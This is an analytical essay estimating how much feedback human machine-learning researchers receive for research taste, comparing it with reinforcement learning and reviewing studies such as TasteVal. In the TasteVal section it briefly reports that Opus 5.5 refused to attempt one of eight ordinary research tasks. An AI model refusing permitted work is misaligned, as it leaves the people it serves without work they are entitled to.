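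Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 difficult pairs. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, and 68% of them had published on their topic. The majority vote in each group of five was correct for 48.9% of the pairs overall, no better than chance. Counting only the best performer on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised accuracy to 60.0%, still below the trained system's 64.4%.

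This gap is less certain than it looks because there were so few pairs. The system got 29 right and the researchers got 22. The researchers also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Each matched the majority of their group 75% of the time, but that majority included their own vote, and five people tossing coins would each match their group's majority 69% of the time.

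It is still surprising that experienced people did so badly. If each of the 1,360 papers that the example researcher reads in ten years contained five comparisons between methods, the researcher would have seen 6,800 pairs, more than the model trained on. One explanation is that both methods in a pair were good enough to appear in a paper, so the test left out the hopeless ideas that experts are probably best at recognizing. Another is that nine minutes is too short. A third is that researchers get little practice at predicting the winner because they usually see it along with the comparison, whereas the model had to predict before every correction. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but all three are compatible with the public record containing more evidence than human readers take from it.

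Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas. Paid researchers in an earlier study had carried out 35 ideas, about half of them machine-generated, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system predicted whether each idea would beat the standard method, and was right about 21 of the 33 that did not end in a tie. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that what the system learned from published papers applies to unpublished ideas.

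In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a similar test from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on one benchmark. They labeled each of 11,488 pairs of methods by which one scored higher. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters picked the higher-scoring method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model that had no special training. The trained model was right 71% of the time when the two scores were close and about 85% when they were further apart.

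This is a less demanding test of foresight than the first one. The training and test methods come from similar years, so the model could learn in hindsight which approaches did well in each period. Nearly all the trained models also favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs, and one began to give recency as a reason for its choices, even though the descriptions had no dates. There is also less evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because Mule and colleagues built them all from 3,586 methods, many of which appear in several pairs.

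The models did much worse outside the field they had trained on. Mule and colleagues tested them on recent leaderboards for subjects such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The best trained model got 49% right and GPT-5 got 46%. A model had to give the same correct answer when the two methods swapped places, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. But the same small model had reached about 71% in its own field and 67% on the test set from Wen and colleagues. Lessons from published results therefore seem to carry over to new papers on similar subjects, but only partly to papers on different ones. This is a reason to give less weight to a paper from a distant field when counting a human reader's feedback.

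Both sets of labels record only which method scored higher, not whether the benchmark matters or either method deserved months of work. A person who could predict every one of these results might still spend a career making small gains on unimportant benchmarks.

### Predicting citations

Citations come closer to measuring importance, and there are far more of them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They define the impact of a paper *p* as the total number of citations it can expect to receive:

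*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁(*p*)] + E[*c*₂(*p*)] + E[*c*₃(*p*)] + …

where *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations in year *t* after publication. In practice, they use the citations a paper has received so far. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they made 720,341 pairs. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and year, and one had many more citations than the other. A model read the two titles and abstracts and had to pick the more cited paper.

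Their best trained model, with 30 billion parameters, was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which appeared after the training period. But GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6% on the older papers and beat the trained model on computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%. That comparison may overstate GPT-5.4's judgement, since its training text could include later papers that cite the older ones. Even so, a general model seems to learn much of what predicts citations without training on citation labels.

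The three projects measure different things, so their accuracies are not comparable.

| Study | Training pairs | What the label measures | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 6,000 | Which method won on more benchmarks in one paper | 77.0% | 51.9% for the same model before training |
| Mule and colleagues | 10,619 | Which method scored higher on one leaderboard | 77.1% | 61.1% for GPT-5 |
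| Tong and colleagues | 720,341 | Which paper has many more citations | 82.7% | 81.6% for GPT-5.4 |

Citations are a weak substitute for taste. The model sees finished abstracts, which usually include the results, while a researcher choosing a project has only a plan. Leaving out pairs with similar citation counts removes the close decisions. A paper's topic also strongly affects its citations, because a paper on a crowded topic has more potential readers to cite it. Matching papers by field only partly corrects for this. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model correctly preferred a paper on an optimization algorithm to one on generating training data, reasoning that methods for producing data go out of date quickly. That is a sensible judgement about topics, but it would help little in choosing between two optimization projects.

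Citation counts also don't account for whether the same work would have happened anyway. Suppose a researcher publishes a method that ten other groups were about to publish, and it gets 500 citations. A second researcher solves a problem that nobody else would have tried for five years and gets 50. The first paper scores higher, although the field would have lost only a few weeks without it. A researcher who learned taste from citation counts would learn to choose problems that many other groups are already about to solve.

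## Adding the counts into one estimate

In a year, the central researcher collects 239 items of feedback: 3 project outcomes, 29 answers from experiments, 186 remarks on research choices, 10 colleagues' projects followed from the start, and 11 useful papers or talks. The raw total means little because a project outcome teaches more than a reviewer's remark, and ten remarks about the same flaw teach less than ten about different flaws. Discounting the items for unreliability and overlap puts them into a common unit.

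### The discount for unreliable feedback

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A judge who is always right supplies one bit per question. A judge who is right with probability *p* supplies

1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H*, the binary entropy, measures how much uncertainty remains after the judge gives a verdict. As the judge's accuracy falls, the information falls much faster. A judge who is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, but one who is right 77% of the time supplies 0.22, and one who is right 60% of the time supplies only 0.03. A judge who is wrong 77% of the time also supplies 0.22 bits, but only to a student who knows to reverse the verdicts.

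The 77% is a convenient example because it is also the rate of agreement on the TASTE pairs and between the two 2021 NeurIPS committees. Accuracy could be higher or lower than agreement. Two equally good judges who make unrelated errors on balanced questions would have to be right 87% of the time to agree 77% of the time. If they share a prejudice, they could agree that often while being right much less often.

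The formula also assumes that both answers are equally likely, but conferences reject most papers. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that one committee accepted 206 of the 882 duplicated papers and the other accepted 195. They disagreed on 203, so both accepted 99 and both rejected 580. Most of their agreements were therefore rejections, as the low acceptance rate alone would predict. From these counts, one committee's decision provides only about 0.08 bits of information about the other's, roughly a third of what the formula gives for 77% agreement.

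Another assumption is that the listener knows how reliable the judge is. Suppose a student believes a critic is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%. If the student's predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, the student scores 0.42 bits worse per question than with no advice. Reviews do change people's minds. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* reports that about half of authors saw their own paper differently after the first reviews, and that more than 30% thought more highly of it. These figures don't show whether the new opinions were more accurate.

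The formula's most important limit is that it covers only verdicts. Suppose a project could have failed for any of 100 equally likely reasons, and an advisor who has read the results names the right one 77% of the time. That explanation carries about 4.3 bits, nearly 20 times as much as a yes-or-no judgement of the same accuracy. A learning curve, which plots a network's error during training, can also carry more than one bit, because its shape may suggest whether the network learned too fast, ran out of useful data or stopped too early.

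### The discount for overlapping feedback

If *n* observations estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*, their average is as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent observations:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, 400 runs are worth 4.95 independent ones. The first 20 are already worth 4.2, so the other 380 add less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a general limit of 1/*r* for equally correlated observations, so no number of runs in this example can be worth more than five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown in the study of decisions that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

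Recent measurements come from panels of language models used as judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling in online shops, used 21 judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel still did better than each of its members, but in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families did not do meaningfully better than the best single judge.

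Researchers in one laboratory may resemble models of one family, since they read the same papers and learned from the same people. But the agreement figures for human reviewers don't give a value of *r*. Only shared mistakes count as overlap, and two good reviewers agree partly because they both see that a paper is good.

The formula doesn't apply when the correlations are very unequal or the observations concern different questions. It can also understate how much a researcher learns by comparing runs instead of averaging them. If the same bug lowers every score by two points, the average is two points too low however many runs it includes, but the difference between two methods is still correct. Shared errors partly cancel in a comparison, which is one reason researchers run the old and new methods with the same code.

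### The combined table

Each cell in the table gives the low, central and high case. M marks an input supported by at least one measurement, and A marks an assumption. The formula divides the items by the number in the overlap column.

| Source | Items per year | Share about project choice | Probability of being right | Overlap | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own project outcomes | 2 / 3 / 5 (A) | 100% (A) | 0.70 / 0.80 / 0.90 (A) | 1 / 1 / 1 (A) | 0.24 / 0.83 / 2.7 |
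| Answers from experiments | 7 / 29 / 145 (M) | 2% / 10% / 30% (A) | 0.65 / 0.75 / 0.85 (A) | 1 / 1 / 2.5 (A) | 0.01 / 0.55 / 6.7 |
| Remarks on choices | 41 / 186 / 670 (M) | 16% / 18% / 17% (A) | 0.60 / 0.68 / 0.77 (A) | 2.1 / 4.5 / 5.4 (A) | 0.09 / 0.70 / 4.7 |
| Projects followed from the start | 2 / 10 / 30 (A) | 100% (A) | 0.65 / 0.75 / 0.85 (A) | 1 / 1 / 1 (A) | 0.13 / 1.9 / 11.7 |
| Papers and talks | 3 / 11 / 83 (M) | 50% (A) | 0.60 / 0.68 / 0.77 (A) | 1 / 1 / 1 (A) | 0.04 / 0.53 / 9.2 |
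| Total | 55 / 239 / 933 | | | | 0.5 / 4.5 / 35 |

For example, in the central row for remarks, 33 of the 186 remarks concern the choice of project, or 11 for each of the three projects. With an assumed correlation of 0.35, close to the figure for the AI judges, 11 remarks count as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.35), or 2.4, independent remarks, which makes 7.3 for the three projects. If each independent remark is right 68% of the time, it supplies 0.096 bits, and the year's remarks supply 0.70 bits. The low and high cases use correlations of 0.5 and 0.2.

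Almost all the values to the right of the item counts in the table are assumptions. The 68% is the TASTE raters' agreement after discussion, used as a stand-in for accuracy. The 2% for experiments reflects the comparison of two network designs, where 1,535 runs gave perhaps two observations about the choice of problem. Other people's projects that the researcher followed from the start get a lower probability than the researcher's own because an observer knows less about why they turned out as they did. The table doesn't discount for overlap between projects, so it overstates the feedback in a group whose members all work on similar things.

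Over ten years, the central researcher gets 45 bits about project choice. Only 8 of these come from the 30 outcomes of their own projects, so other sources supply more than four-fifths of the total. The researcher learns as much as they would from about 160 outcomes of their own. The ten-year total is 5 bits in the low case, equivalent to 43 outcomes, and 350 bits in the high case, equivalent to about 660. The low case combines every pessimistic input and the high case every optimistic one, so few real researchers would be near either.

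Multiplying the two discounts is only an approximation, and it fails in the high case, where the outcome, the remarks and the experimental answers for a single project add up to 2.8 bits. The answer to one yes-or-no question gives at most one bit, so this total makes sense only if the feedback addresses several questions about the project, such as whether it was feasible and whether anyone needed it. Capping each of the researcher's own projects at one bit would lower the high total from 35 bits a year to 26.

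The table also counts every remark as a bare verdict. If a tenth of the 7.3 effective remarks were as specific as the advisor's 4.3-bit explanation, the central total would rise from 4.5 to 7.6 bits a year. Some of that extra information would help the researcher fix the current project but do little to help them choose the next one.

### The total for experiment-level taste

The same method gives a much larger total for experiment-level taste. The central estimate is 22 bits a year, of which 15 come from experiments. It includes all 29 experimental answers, each assumed to be right 90% of the time, and half of the papers and talks. It also includes the other 153 remarks, about five for each question. Because remarks about the same experiment overlap, these count as 61 independent remarks.

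| Bits over ten years | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project-level taste, own outcomes only | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Project-level taste, all sources | 5 | 45 | 350 |
| Experiment-level taste, all sources | 23 | 218 | 1,910 |

For experiment-level taste, the low row is based on answers being right 80% of the time, and the high row on 95%. The totals for the two kinds of taste shouldn't be added, because some experimental answers count towards both.

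A researcher therefore gets nearly five times as much information about experiments as about projects, even after the discounts. But the answers within one project may overlap, because they often come from the same code and data, and one bug could invalidate all ten. If the correlation among them were 0.35, the central total for experiments would fall from 22 bits a year to 10, about twice the total for project-level taste.

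### Four ways to miscount

People who argue about how much feedback researchers get often make one of four counting errors. The table shows how each would change the central total for project-level taste.

| Error | Change to the calculation | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.5 |
| Treating volume as information | Every item left after the other discounts counts as a full bit | 29 |
| Treating related runs as independent | The 232 runs that did not fail replace the 29 answers | 8.3 |
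| Counting a repeated result again | Reviewers' remarks get a separate overlap discount from everyone else's | 5.0 |
| Counting feedback on execution as feedback on choice | Every experimental answer, paper and remark counts, including 372 remarks on writing and code | 5.9 |
| All four together | Every raw item counts as a full bit | 814 |

The first error distorts the estimate more than any other single error, because most feedback is unreliable and unreliable feedback counts for much less. People make this error when they cite the number of papers a researcher skims or the hours a researcher spends in meetings.

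Repetition is harder to notice. Suppose an advisor says in March that a baseline is too weak, and a reviewer writes the same thing in October. The reviewer's remark is useful confirmation if the two noticed the problem independently, but it adds nothing if the reviewer heard the objection from the advisor at a workshop. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this situation for a decision maker whose experts' opinions are dependent because they share information. In the table, discounting the reviewers separately raises the effective number of remarks from 7.3 to 12.8 a year, but this assumes that reviewers and colleagues never have the same mistaken idea.

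Counting feedback on execution adds little by itself, because the overlap discount limits how much additional remarks can add. Eleven remarks about a project count as 2.4 independent ones, and all 186 remarks on a single project's choices, writing and code would count as only 2.8. But someone who makes all four errors removes every limit and gets a total 180 times too high. Most of the gap between "a few dozen outcomes" and "thousands of lessons" comes from combining these errors.

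### The assumptions that matter most

To show which input affects the total most, the next table sets each input in turn to its low or high value and keeps the others at their central values. With every input at its central value, the total is 4.5 bits a year.

| Input changed | Total with the low value | Total with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right, all sources | 1.6 | 9.5 |
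| Number of projects followed from the start | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Feedback from papers and talks | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| Number of own projects | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Share of experimental answers about project choice | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Correlation between remarks | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Remarks about project choice | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Reliability changes the total most, by a factor of six, but nobody has measured it directly. A study comparing researchers' judgements of a few hundred projects with the projects' eventual value would improve this estimate more than any further counting.

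In the central case, the other people's projects that a researcher follows supply 42% of the information about project choice, more than twice as much as the researcher's own projects. This result depends on the guess that a researcher closely follows ten a year and on the assumption that watching a project teaches almost as much as doing one. If an observer were right about a project only 65% of the time instead of 75%, the contribution from other people's projects would fall from 1.9 bits to 0.7.

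The dispute over whether small experiments teach project choice matters less for the total. Even if all 29 answers taught project choice, the total would rise only to 5.3 bits, because ten answers about the same project overlap heavily. If the answers were independent, the total would be 9.4 bits and the dispute would matter a good deal.

Extra critique adds even less. Raising the number of remarks on project choice from 33 to 115 a year adds less than 0.1 bits, because the people making them are assumed to share many of the same errors. A researcher would gain more from one critic with a different background than from another 80 remarks by the usual critics.

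The estimate for experiment-level taste depends most on the number of questions answered. The central total of 22 bits a year falls to 6 with seven questions and rises to 92 with 145. Varying reliability moves the total only between 10 and 36. The number of questions is largely a guess, so the larger of the two totals is no better established than the smaller one.

### Loss of value over time

Adding up ten years of feedback also means assuming that a lesson from the first year is still as useful in the tenth. Some researchers describe taste as losing value as the field changes, because intuitions formed on old problems apply less well to new ones. Machine learning changes quickly enough for this to matter. For example, someone who learned in 2020 that models should grow much faster than their training data had to unlearn it in 2022.

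Suppose a researcher gains *y* bits a year and keeps a fraction *d* of their value from one year to the next. After *T* years, the current value is

*y*(1 − *d*^*T*) / (1 − *d*)

If lessons lose half their value every three years, *d* is 0.79, and the central researcher's 45 bits are worth 20 after ten years. If the half-life is five years, they are worth 26. With the three-year half-life, a second decade would double the lifetime total to 90 bits but raise the current value only from 20 to 22. Most of an experienced researcher's current advantage would then come from lessons learned in the past few years.

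Slow feedback loses the most value. If it takes three years to learn whether anyone built on a project, then with a three-year half-life that feedback has lost half its value by the time it arrives, while an experimental result has lost little. Project-level taste is therefore harder to maintain than one would expect from the yearly totals.

Lessons go out of date at different rates. Repeating a run to check a surprising result was sound practice 20 years ago and still is, while a sense of which network designs are promising may be out of date within two years. The half-lives used here are guesses, and a researcher working on a slow-moving theoretical question would keep far more of the 45 bits.

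### Reinforcement learning in the same units

The same calculation applies to reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *s*, each reward carries at most *H*(*s*) bits. That is one bit at a success rate of 50%, when the result is hardest to predict, and 0.08 bits at 1%, when failure is almost certain. The essay *bits per sample* compares this with being told the right answer, which carries −log₂ *s* bits. At a success rate of 1%, that is 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the reward.

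In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much information a model gets from a group of eight attempts at the same task. A group with four successes carries 1 bit per attempt, a group with two carries 0.81, and a group with one carries 0.54. Training programs usually discard groups in which every attempt had the same result, because there is nothing to compare. If the true success rate is 50%, 99% of groups are kept. At 12.5%, 66% are kept, and the same formula gives about 8% for a success rate of 1%.

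They then tested whether moving the success rate towards 50% made training faster. When a model mostly failed at a task, they had it continue from partway through one of its own successful attempts, and when it mostly succeeded, they had it continue from partway through a failed attempt. On software repair tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model reached its previous best level in half the usual time, and a 32-billion-parameter model took about two-thirds of the usual time. Part of the saving came from replaying steps the model would otherwise have had to generate, so the speedup can't all be attributed to more informative rewards.

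Several organisations have estimated how much information a whole training process contains. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* assumes one bit per attempt. By that measure, the lab's training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplied about 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, supplied 5.3 million. Both figures are upper limits. If DeepSeek's model had succeeded only 1% of the time throughout, the limit would be about 430,000 bits.

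A model generates a lot of text for each bit of information it gets from reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a long reasoning attempt takes more than 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments), so this training yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, it may yield less than 1 bit per million tokens. Pretraining offers about 3 bits per token for most of its length. The essay adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a grader who scores partial success could supply more than one bit per attempt.

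| Learner | Period | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Central researcher, project-level taste | Ten years | 45 |
| Central researcher, experiment-level taste | Ten years | 218 |
| Central researcher, every raw item as a full bit | Ten years | 8,140 |
| Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics training | One training process | at most 320,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | One training process | at most 5.3 million |

DeepSeek's model received up to 100,000 times as many bits as the researcher got about project choice. The comparison is uneven because the researcher's 45 bits were discounted and the model's 5.3 million were not. If each raw item of the researcher's feedback also counted as a full bit, the ratio would fall to about 650. The researcher's figures also leave out nearly everything the researcher sees and reads that isn't a verdict. *bits per sample* gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another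 company, who learned very little of what she knows from the one bit recording whether her last company succeeded.

A bit's usefulness also depends on its source. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%. Training it to imitate worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, raised the score only to 83%. Morris and colleagues explain that a reward carries little information, but all of it concerns success, while a worked solution mixes the useful steps with incidental wording that the model also has to learn. The model had already learned most of the mathematics it needed, and may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

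*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why reinforcement learning can improve a model within ten steps when, judging by the count of bits, it should be hopelessly slow. Most of the information in pretraining is about the next word and has little to do with whether the model completes a particular task, while the few bits in a reward are all about the task. Those bits are enough only when the model needs a small change, and a model could never learn a language from scratch with them.

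## What the estimate implies for training AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model that carries out research by itself, using tools to search the literature, write code and run experiments. Developers can easily reward an agent when a program can score its work within minutes, but it may take months or years to learn whether a research project was worth doing. People who think this won't matter much often point to human researchers. Their argument has three premises:

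1. People acquire good research taste from a few dozen project outcomes.
2. If people can do this, a machine can also learn research taste from little reward.
3. If little reward is enough, slow feedback need not hold back AI research agents.

### How the count affects the argument

The count is evidence against the first premise, because in the central estimate the example researcher's 30 project outcomes supply less than a fifth of the feedback about project choice.

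This correction weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because the total is still very small compared with what a single reinforcement learning process may supply. But the estimate covers only verdicts, and researchers also read papers, watch experiments and hear colleagues explain their plans. They can acquire taste from few verdicts while observing a lot of research, so their example doesn't show that the verdicts alone would have been enough.

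The second premise assumes that a machine can learn from the same evidence as efficiently as a person. Even if it can, the third premise has a gap, because the researcher needed ten years to see 30 outcomes. Developers could start 30 projects at once and get all the outcomes in the time one project takes, but then no project could use what was learned from another.

The case for the third premise is stronger if an agent can judge its own progress before the outcome arrives. *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste* argues that the length of a task matters less than how well the model has learned to evaluate its own work, how well it explores, and how much it can still change with later training. An agent that evaluates its own work well could learn during a project as well as at the end. But the essay also says that models have improved steadily at mathematics and coding while lagging in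 long-term research taste.

### Whether machines can get the same feedback

If human researchers get a lot of feedback, they are no longer proof that a little is enough. But machines may be able to get much of the same feedback. Researchers publish AI papers about a thousand times faster than the central researcher reads them, and developers can include most of them in a model's training data. Models trained on past papers have already learned to predict which of two methods did better. An agent can also run small experiments day and night, and these take little compute.

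The usual reply is that researchers seldom record the most useful evidence. They rarely publish failures, and hardly anyone writes down what a colleague said at lunch or why a group dropped an idea after two weeks. In the central estimate, experiments, papers and talks together supply only 24% of the information about project choice. The rest comes from the researcher's own projects, critique, and colleagues' projects followed from the start. Some of that is public, such as conference reviews, but most is not. Reading a thousand times as many papers adds little evidence about failures if nearly all of them describe successes.

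Developers could collect some of the missing evidence. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on experimentation in AI, suggests giving models laboratory notes and interviews with experts. It warns that people usually learn more from doing research than from reading or talking about it, and that much research taste is implicit or proprietary. An archive of this material would also go out of date, so developers would have to keep adding to it.

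*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine can learn from recorded critique. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 machine-written research ideas. For each researcher, Gu and colleagues trained one model to predict the ratings, then used its predictions as the reward for training a second model to generate ideas. On new requests, the first model predicted which of two ideas would be rated higher with 77% accuracy for one researcher and 80% for the other. When the researchers compared the second model's ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, they preferred the second model's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and 17 of 30. If they had chosen at random, results at least this favorable to the second model would occur about 10% and 29% of the time.

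At the central estimate of 33 remarks on project choice a year, a researcher would need 60 years to hear as many judgements as each of these researchers supplied. Developers can therefore collect a lot of critique if they pay for it. But the ratings record only how much someone liked an idea, and nobody carried out the ideas to see whether the raters were right. A model trained on these ratings would learn the raters' mistakes as well as their taste.

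### Four possible cases

The implications for AI agents therefore depend on whether human researchers get rich or sparse feedback, and whether machines can get the same feedback. The table shows what to expect in each case.

| | Machines can get the feedback | Machines can't get the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback is rich** | Agents' taste improves as developers train them on more papers and experiments | Agents get better at engineering, but their taste lags until developers record more of what researchers do or let agents run whole projects |
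| **Human feedback is sparse** | Agents already have as much evidence as people, so any remaining gap comes from how well they learn | A few dozen long projects could supply the missing evidence, if agents learned as much from each as people do |

The original argument is strongest if researchers get little feedback and AI agents can get the same kind. Developers would then need to build a model that learns as efficiently as a person, but could worry less about finding more reward. If researchers get a lot of feedback and agents can get it too, the prospects for agents may be just as good, but human researchers would no longer be evidence that a little feedback is enough.

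If human researchers get rich feedback that machines can't get, slow feedback is the greatest obstacle to training AI research agents. An agent would have to learn from its own experience what researchers learn from years of conversations and abandoned projects. A company that kept its researchers' messages, run logs and project plans would have an advantage over one that relied on published papers.

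Agents may be able to get feedback on choosing experiments more easily than on choosing projects. For the researcher in the central estimate, most feedback about experiments comes from small experiments of a kind an agent can run itself, while feedback about project choice comes mainly from sources that nobody records. If feedback is what limits agents, they should become good at choosing experiments well before they become good at choosing projects.

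### Prior knowledge and reasoning

All four cases assume that people acquire their taste mainly from feedback on research. A rival explanation is that taste comes mostly from prior knowledge and reasoning. *The Trap of the Three Buckets* (2026), a blog post on human learning, gives the example of a child who sees one dog and can then recognize others, having already spent years learning about objects, movement and animals. Similarly, a physicist who solves a problem quickly relies on years of earlier learning.

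A new PhD student also starts with a lot of knowledge, including mathematics, programming and some idea of what makes an explanation convincing. A few bits of feedback could be enough to adapt that knowledge to a new field. Similarly, a language model got much better at school mathematics after researchers adjusted only 13 numbers.

If this explanation is right, the number of project outcomes matters much less to the argument. A model that has read most of the scientific literature might need very little feedback, even if human researchers get a lot. But if knowledge and reasoning were nearly enough, a well-read newcomer should choose projects about as well as an experienced researcher, and mentors usually report that they don't. *You can't skip exploration* argues that experts who move to a new field almost always need to become familiar with it before they can contribute. They may gain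 some of that familiarity by reading, which a model can also do, so these observations don't settle the question.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) directly tests how well models choose experiments. It gives models and human experts the same research problems and measures how much progress they make with their experiments. Earlier tests, such as the TASTE benchmark, compared models' opinions of proposals with experts' opinions.

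The test has eight tasks, including choosing training data, training language models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them, but they published one unused example. In it, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A program then trains a small language model on the chosen text and measures how well the model predicts new text in each language.

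To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. It must not add ideas of its own, and another model rejects descriptions too vague to carry out. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor and last up to 120 hours in total. The model being tested receives a score after each submission, but the final result depends on separate data hidden from it.

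The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding model and limits. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand, but did not allow them to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

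The main measure is compute efficiency. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's efficiency is 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score. The table also compares final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute efficiency (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per attempt |
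|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 28 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model tested, would need about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best experts did in 40 hours. It is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its result. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the newest models against an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and then converted the results into human terms, which adds uncertainty.

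By this measure, the efficiency of the best models doubled about every three months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Much of the recent improvement therefore came from reaching good solutions with less computing, not from finding far better ones.

The models still had weaknesses in experiment-level taste. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

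### Unclear goals and new ideas

Researchers often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress. To test how models cope with this, Jaffe and Sherburn created versions of four tasks in which the researcher didn't know the scoring method and couldn't see scores. Efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5.

Both models therefore lost roughly half their efficiency, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The models usually built their own tests, and Opus 5.0 often did so with public data chosen to resemble the hidden data. The human experts never attempted these versions, so it is unclear how much efficiency they would have lost. The comparison still suggests that some of the models' success depends on having a clear score.

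Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 solutions that the tested models had chosen as their final answers. A solution counted as invented if at least one of its main parts did not exist in the literature. None qualified, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. The better attempts mostly combined known methods or changed one of them.

The experts' solutions included no inventions either, so the models weren't necessarily less inventive. The tasks may have rewarded a good combination of known methods more than a new idea, especially with 40 hours of computing. TasteVal therefore can't show whether either group could find an idea that starts a new field.

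The test also leaves out the choice of problem, because every task came with a question that somebody had already judged worth asking. Scoring a solution usually took under ten minutes, and the whole 40-hour computing budget was about a twentieth of what an average training run used in the Moshi project. These are good conditions for learning and using experiment-level taste, but researchers choosing a long project seldom have any of them.

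This limit matters for forecasts of AI progress. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview from before TasteVal, the forecaster described better taste as multiplying the value of experiments. He said hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly AI taste improves as models become more capable.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into a forecasting model that Lifland helped to build. The result raised the probability from 51% to 88% that improvements in taste alone would make AI progress keep accelerating. But the calculation assumes that models improve at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments, and the difference in feedback between the two is a reason to doubt that assumption.

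### Agents with open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that had no automatic score. They took one question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The first was how a language model's personality traits are organized and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects.

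An agent based on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and access to processors and the web to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The human researchers who had spent months on the same questions reviewed the two resulting papers, scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and rejected both.

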